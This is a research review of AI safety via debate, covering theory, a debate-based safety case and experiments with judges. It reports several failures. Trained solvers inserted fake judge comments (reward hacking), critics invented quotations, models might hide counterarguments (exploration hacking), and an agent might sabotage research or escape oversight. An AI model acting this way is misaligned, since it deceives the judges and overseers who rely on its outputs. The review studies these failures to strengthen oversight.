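| 2 | 256 | 12,700 | 12,800 |
| 9 | 2 | 93 | 193 |

After nine choices, only the numbers 41 and 52 remain. Alice has said that their sum is 193, but the judge can see that it is 93. A tenth choice would leave a single number, which the judge could look up in the list.

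The judge has done ten additions, nine to check that each pair of subtotals matched the total above it and one at the end. Adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023. For a list of about a million numbers, the judge would need only 20 additions. If Alice's original total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals every time, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he chose.

The same method can work without arithmetic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate over a pull request. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coding system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the project uses a different version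 of the library. The judge can check which version the project uses without understanding the rest of the code.

### What one adviser or two debaters can show a judge

Theorists describe the judge's abilities in terms of polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. By contrast, trying every setting of a row of on-off switches takes exponential time, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

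| Who helps the judge | What a polynomial-time judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Problems the judge can solve directly | P |
| One adviser | Problems with a solution the judge can check | NP |
| Two debaters who play perfectly | Problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take | PSPACE |

Finding a school timetable without clashes is an NP problem. The search may take a very long time, but the judge can quickly check a timetable that an adviser supplies. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is a PSPACE problem. No single list of moves proves that a player can win, because the opponent might have replied differently. If two debaters play the game perfectly, the result settles the question, and the judge only has to enforce the rules and count the score.

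A single adviser can do more if the judge can ask a series of random questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this setup also covers every problem in PSPACE. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that his method needs an exact mathematical description of the calculation, which nobody can write for human judgement. Adding a second debater removes that requirement.

The judge may not have to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues consider questions that a circuit of simple logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify Bob's gate and three to check it.

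These results assume optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best statement available, however much computation that takes. In the dispute over the sum, for example, Bob has to know the right total for each half. The results also assume that the judge never gets the last step wrong, and they do not show how training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

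### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Bob knows from a reliable bank statement that Alice's total is wrong, but can't recompute either half of the list, so he has to guess at every step which half contains the error. If the error is in a single number, the chance that ten guesses in a row lead him to it is one in 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this kind of lie an obfuscated argument. They had people debate questions, many of them physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

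Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell whether a factor lies below a given number could find the factors by repeatedly halving the range. The lie takes seconds to tell and may be impossible to refute in practice, whereas debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

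The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano accepted that a judge might learn to recognise the RSA trick, but for all the physics questions they studied, they thought they could construct dishonest arguments that nobody could distinguish from honest ones.

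They also describe how a dishonest debater can construct one. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that seven of them are all true is less than 1%, so the argument almost certainly includes a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

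Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must be short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion false. They believe that many important decisions do not rest on arguments like these. An expert with long experience may be justified in being 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

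### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the dispute over the sum, Alice would write down all 1,023 running totals. Bob would repeat the additions until he found a mistake, and the judge would repeat that one addition.

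The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so a person assessing a contract hundreds of pages long might have to judge only a few sentences.

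People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which human judgements are probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if the share who say so is too far from 75%.

This version works well only if small changes in people's judgements have a limited effect on the final answer. A number K measures that effect. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. Even if K is 1, the published rules require the judge to estimate people's agreement to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes roughly 20 million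 judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would need a test that uses far fewer judgements.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer by a short calculation whose human-checkable version would be far too long to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about certain questions.

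### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to breaking arguments down step by step, but no longer require Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and divides that claim the same way. She gains if Bob's next estimates move in the direction she predicted, and loses if they move the other way. At the last step, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

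Suppose Alice's argument contains one false claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the error in the same way at the next step, he will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little. Under the older rules she would probably have won, because Bob could not find the false claim.

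Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every claim in her argument and the argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, there is a Bob with more computing power who can win on average.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cannot add up to a large error in its conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures this. If each supporting claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. A low ρ means a stable argument.

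| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a claim (66 do) | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 studies support a claim (50 do) | 1 | 50 |
| A proof has 99 steps, all of which must hold | 1 | 99 |

If Alice's only honest argument is unstable, she loses, because the rules cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. This makes the method safer but less useful. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof-checking program such as Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

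The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how that version defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The corrected theorem still covers only average performance over many questions, so Bob may fail on a particular one. Bob also has to adapt to a strategy Alice has already chosen, and his best reply may be complicated.

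Finding a good Bob may be harder still. The proof shows that one exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to obtain. The limit on Bob's size also rises steeply with q, the number of claims at each step, because it includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten.

### How many debates it takes to catch a lie

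*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that part. He does not need to know which part is false.

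If Alice has lied, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part at each step. Over d steps, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters have to repeat the debate about ρ^d times.

Suppose every claim depends on a majority of 99 smaller ones, Alice says two-thirds of those are true, and the argument is three levels deep. Since ρ is about 4, Bob should catch a lie within about 4³ = 64 debates on average. Checking every claim at the lowest level would mean 99³ = 970,299 checks. In the dispute over the sum, however, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2. With ten levels, if Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, as many as there are numbers in the list.

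These rules have two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts. Bob and the judge will together always need about ρ^d such verdicts.

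Chen and colleagues question whether a second debater is necessary, objecting that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Their method uses a single untrusted AI, and one version works for calculations that give the same result even if a small share of the human judgements is wrong. If the result would hold with 1% of the judgements wrong, the judge would need to check on the order of 100 of them. For a single step, this robustness condition is a special case of the one Li and colleagues use. Much of the benefit in both proofs may therefore come from requiring robust arguments rather than from having an opponent.

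### Can training find the winning strategy?

A winning strategy is useful only if the debaters can learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to work out from the verdicts how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues think learning deserves more attention because AI's advantage over people probably comes from what it has learned about the world, not from raw computing power.

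In one example, Bob's worst case is to lose every round whatever he says. If he cares only about limiting his worst-case losses, he has no reason to object to anything. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer that such a Bob never refutes. If she does, she keeps winning, so she never tries another answer and is wrong every time. The problem goes away if Bob's training ignores the rounds he could not have won.

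That change does not always help. Lechner and colleagues construct another problem in which opponents who train this way can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from the judge.

Mistakes by the judge can also do disproportionate damage. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good learner's error rate approaches the share of labels that are wrong, but in some debates the debaters' error rate may never do so. If the debaters would make d mistakes before learning a subject from a perfect judge, then for some subjects a judge who gets k rounds wrong can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. Lechner and colleagues designed these problems to be difficult, so training on ordinary questions may go better.

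### A safety case based on debate

In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one depends on four claims:

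1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training will keep that share small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in its particular setting.

The second claim is about the rules of the game. The developer has to prove that debaters are mostly honest in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. The first claim is about the model that training produced. A debater can learn only from arguments it tries. If Bob never makes a certain objection, training can't reward him for it, and Alice can keep telling the lie it would expose. The model could therefore be dishonest even if the rules were perfect.

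A model might even deliberately avoid a good counterargument so that training does not reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. To rule this out, the developer needs evidence that the model has not passed up strategies that would have earned a much higher reward. But thorough exploration does not by itself make a model honest, because if the judge rewards persuasive lies, a model that explores thoroughly will learn to tell them.

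Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get reliable evidence about exploration. One idea is to freeze Alice after training and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing well, but the same could happen if Bob were also holding back.

The claim about honesty has gaps too. Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, but it helps only with questions that have stable arguments. Judges may share biases that a debater can exploit. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training, but Lechner and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this.

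The company would limit the harm from any remaining errors by running the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and resetting it after each run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.5% of them are harmful. The company could tolerate those five or so harmful actions if sabotage required 50. This reasoning fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs, or if a single error could be disastrous.

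Buhl and colleagues judged the argument as a whole "not strong with current techniques". They also noted that most experiments had tested only simple forms of debate, in which debaters rarely broke an argument down through many levels.

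## Experiments on debate: when it helps a weaker judge

The proofs about debate describe what ideal debaters would do. Most experiments with real people and AI models test whether a judge who hears a debate picks the right answer more often.

In the usual design, the debaters can read a text, such as a short story, that the judge cannot see. The judge must choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about the text, and each debater argues for one of them. Hiding the text imitates the gap between an expert and a layperson. A judge who guesses will be right half the time.

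Researchers compare debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answers without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can often ask questions. The researchers usually assign the adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time.

Assigning the adviser an answer to defend can make debate look better than it is. Suppose an honest adviser knows the right answer to 90% of the questions. In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, a judge who always agrees will be right 90% of the time. If researchers assign the correct answer half the time, the same judge will be right only 50% of the time, which is much easier for debate to beat. But assigning answers lets researchers test how well a judge copes with an adviser who argues for something false.

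### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used it only to help a judge with a single decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model rewarded according to another model's verdicts often learns to exploit that judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

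The researchers set competition mathematics problems with known answers, and used the answers only to measure the results. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to write solutions, which the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

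Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned tricks such as adding fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the solver did not learn this trick, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy with debate stayed stable as training continued. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train for too long.

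The comparison is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate used in the others, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking, though the critic clearly changed which tricks the solver learned.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words solved this, but a short criticism may not be enough to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic was winning with spurious objections.

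Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no chance to reply. But its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

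In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, with or without a critic, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### Does the critic need to learn?

A critic might help simply by giving the judge a second opinion, even if it never learns to beat the solver. The research group Arcadia Alignment investigated this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers imitated training by generating many versions of each speech and selecting those most likely to win. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results.

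On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective criticisms gave no clear improvement over using ordinary ones. Letting the solver reply helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from better criticisms. Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the critic after finding in early trials that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia selected only from speeches the model could already produce, whereas in a long training run a solver can learn new tricks that a fixed critic does not recognise.

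### When the judge can read everything

In many real tasks, such as code review, the judge can see all the evidence but may lack the skill to assess it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not score well by approving everything.

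| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
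| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The range for the third pair comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. The checking figures come from a review of cases where the judge reached the right verdict.

Debate helped in the three critic-judge pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the three that benefited were also the most capable.

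Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge approved a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. A second adviser who also argued for a solution did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems. A critic could point to a specific input on which the program failed, and the judge could check it.

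Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference, and judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a method for single decisions that uses less computation, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once and the judge decides. This is closer to peer review than to the long, branching debates in the proofs. Their results do not show whether extra rounds would be useful in training.

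### People judging disputed facts

Judges often have an opinion before a debate begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The models had scientific sources to cite. The study ran 448 sessions of each method, and most people took part in several.

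Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study of 507 people. Each person judged only one question about a technology such as supersonic aircraft, and about half began with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
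|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate did better than consultancy by ten percentage points overall. Among sceptics the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance. Consultancy did worse partly because advisers talked people out of correct answers. When an adviser argued for a falsehood, people who had been right switched in about half of the sessions. People's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right in debate than in consultancy.

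The 16-point improvement in the technology study is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group began slightly above it, so some of the improvement might have occurred anyway. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance, since the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people.

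Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people who had watched debates. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. More confident judgments were again more accurate. Those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

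### Debates that make AI judges less accurate

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little room to improve, and a persuasive false argument can still mislead it.

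The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate reinforced Claude Sonnet 4's false belief, lowering its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to believe something may affect a model differently from a real prior belief, so these figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave without the instruction.

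Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge gave in to the others 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge changed its mind 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models, although for panels of three the reversal could be due to chance. Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, as with the AI checkers that missed the same errors.

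Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with AI judges. Judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither shows that AI judges in general are better or worse than people.

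### Widening the gap in ability

Debate would be most useful if it still worked when the debaters were far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes as this gap grows. Language models of different abilities played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it. In the debate game, the judge had to pick the right answer to questions that test common misconceptions.

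The study measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. When two players' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker player should win about one game in eleven. More capable judges did better in the debate game, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set, more capable judges had hardly any advantage.

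Engels and colleagues then used these trends to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link does, so if each of three links worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work only 51% of the time.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
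| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor (the game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate leads partly because its rules make guessing easier. A judge choosing between two sides is right about half the time by chance, while a guess is much less likely to identify one traitor among six players. The estimates also come from fitted curves rather than observed chains of oversight, and they fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. The game assumes that the debaters oppose each other, so it would not test whether two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

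### Earlier experiments and hidden stories

The first experiments with language tasks used human debaters. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published two studies based on QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages. Neither one nor two rounds of arguments significantly improved the accuracy of judges who could not read the whole passage.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer, interactive debates between skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Their paper, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), reports that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, Julian Michael added that debate gave judges a more realistic idea of how likely they were to be right. GPT-4 debaters did not produce the same benefit.

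In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive, and judges became more accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The judges could not read the stories being debated, so much of the benefit may have come from learning what was in them.

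*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges were more accurate with debate than unaided when the text was hidden from them, but results were mixed when they could see everything. Better debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

Later work confirms that debate's advantage on texts hidden from the judge doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks. The study by Elasky and colleagues helps explain the mixed results, since a critic who is no better than the judge can add little. Michael and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their own study, where judges began without strong opinions, and research on disputed facts has filled it.

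### Why verified quotations matter

A judge who cannot read the story needs some way to tell whether the debaters are making up evidence. In many of these experiments, the debaters quote from the text and software confirms that the words appear there. Suppose a character says, "I never took the money." One debater quotes this to show that the character is innocent. The other quotes the next line, where the character admits to lying. Both quotations are genuine, but only the second debater has a reason to supply the missing context.

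A single adviser can leave out the second line. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancy experiments to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman argued that evidence the judge can check stops debaters from making things up. On other tasks, the evidence might be a scientific paper or a program that the judge can run. Without such evidence, a confident falsehood is harder to expose. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about pictures the judge cannot see, in which an eloquent description of something that isn't in the picture can lead to the wrong answer.

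Evidence also has to be something the judge will check. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge had the full solution and still accepted the critic's invented quotations. Software could have rejected them, but it could not have determined whether a genuine quotation revealed a mathematical error.

### How length, order and confidence sway judges

In early training trials at DeepMind, longer arguments won debates, and bold type and emphatic language sometimes helped the critic even after the researchers limited its word count. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that judges also favoured whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues later had both debaters speak at the same time. They also ran each debate with the two sides' arguments in the opposite order.

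Style and substance can be hard to separate. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), raters compared a language model with human experts in formal debates. The model scored higher for clarity and confidence but about the same for evidence and originality. Its clearer, more confident presentation did not bring many extra wins, as it won 51.2% of its debates. The experiment did not test whether raters chose the true side.

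A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still be unable to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to set a critic's reward. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

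### Replies from debate's proponents

Supporters of debate object that many of these experiments test how well it settles single questions, whereas they want to use it to train models to be honest. Kenton and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to remain optimistic despite their mixed results, though they consider testing single decisions a sensible first step.

A judge can be useful for training even if it is sometimes wrong. If the winner of each debate gets one point and the judge is right 60% of the time, an honest debater earns 0.6 points on average and a dishonest one earns 0.4. Over many debates, the model should learn that honesty earns more points. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring this difference directly, as the advantage a method gives to honesty over deception.

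But this argument works only if the judge's errors are fairly random, and the critic that won by writing at length exploited a consistent bias.

Training results so far give the proponents some support. An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training debaters on stories hidden from the judge made the judge more accurate. The DeepMind experiment went further by improving the solver's own answers, on problems the judge could see in full.

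Supporters also expect debate to become more useful as models improve. Michael argued in his talk that debate helps once the debaters are strong enough, which would explain why human debaters succeeded in 2023 and GPT-4 did not. His team's analysis of the judges' mistakes suggested that better training and tools for judges could also help. But stronger debaters may also be better at manipulating the judge.

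Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether their results extend beyond problems whose answers researchers can verify. In mathematics, a critic can point to a faulty step, but in a dispute about values or an ambiguous research result, the judge may have no comparable way to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

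## How courts, peer review and code review compare with debate

Most experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers already know. Courts, journals and software projects have to settle disputes without a known answer, so their experience could help predict how debate would work on such questions. The more closely they resemble debate, the more their experience helps. The entries in this table are inferences from how each arrangement works, not ratings from a published study.

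| Feature | Courts | Peer review | Code review | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one side's gain the other's loss? | Mostly, but both can save money by settling | No | No | Yes |
| Are the sides equally able? | Often not | It varies, and the author knows more about the work | The maintainer usually knows the project better | Yes, if they are copies of one model |
| Does someone contest every claim? | No, only those worth disputing | No | No | No, but a debater can gain by contesting any false one |
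| Can the judge confirm a disputed point? | Easily if a case is missing, less easily if a brief misdescribes it | Often not without the data | Often, by running the code | The proofs assume so |
| Who pays for checking? | The opponent, who sometimes recovers fees | Unpaid reviewers | Maintainers, with their time | The AI's developer |
| Does the result change what the producer does later? | Sometimes, through sanctions | Sometimes, through rejection | Sometimes, through rejection | Yes, through training |

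### How an opponent narrows a dispute

In courts and in debate, an opponent can turn a broad disagreement into a narrow one that the judge can settle. In *Mata*, Judge Castel only had to ask for copies of the missing cases to see that something was wrong, without deciding whether the suit was filed too late. In the debate over the sum of 1,024 numbers, Bob leads the judge to two numbers that anyone can add. In code review, a maintainer can narrow a disagreement in the same way by naming an input on which a program fails, as critics did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

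This saves the judge work only if the judge can trust the claims that nobody disputed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the citations in a set of briefs are false. If opponents report 95% of the false ones and no genuine ones, only about 0.6% of the remaining citations are false, and the judge can reasonably leave those unchecked. If opponents report only 30% of the false ones, about 7% of the remaining citations are false, not much better than the original 10%.

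In theory, debaters have a reason to challenge a false claim, because they may lose if they ignore it. Opposing lawyers often have less reason to do so. As *Nuvola* and *Dec* showed, they may not check citations if they expect to win anyway or agree with the point being made.

The judge can also make a mistake when checking the disputed point. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this with two error rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these were 5% and 10%, a false claim would survive a check at most 15% of the time. Both rates should be low for a missing case, but they are probably much higher for a misdescribed one. Nobody seems to have measured them for judges.

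### Where the likeness fails

Reviewers and maintainers do not argue the opposite side. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong can recommend acceptance, so the recommendation carries some information, but nobody has then made the best case against the paper. In code review, the maintainer usually both reviews the change and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. A maintainer reviewing an agent's pull request is in much the same position. Evidence from code review therefore seems more relevant to consultancy, the baseline that debate is compared with, than to debate.

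Opposing lawyers can settle a case before trial. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a dispute over $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $30,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $70,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial. If they settle, the judge may never rule on any false citations in their filings.

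In debate, one side's reward is the other's loss, so no deal over the reward can benefit both. Two systems that also had other goals could still cooperate, but Engels and colleagues left this possibility out of their experiments.

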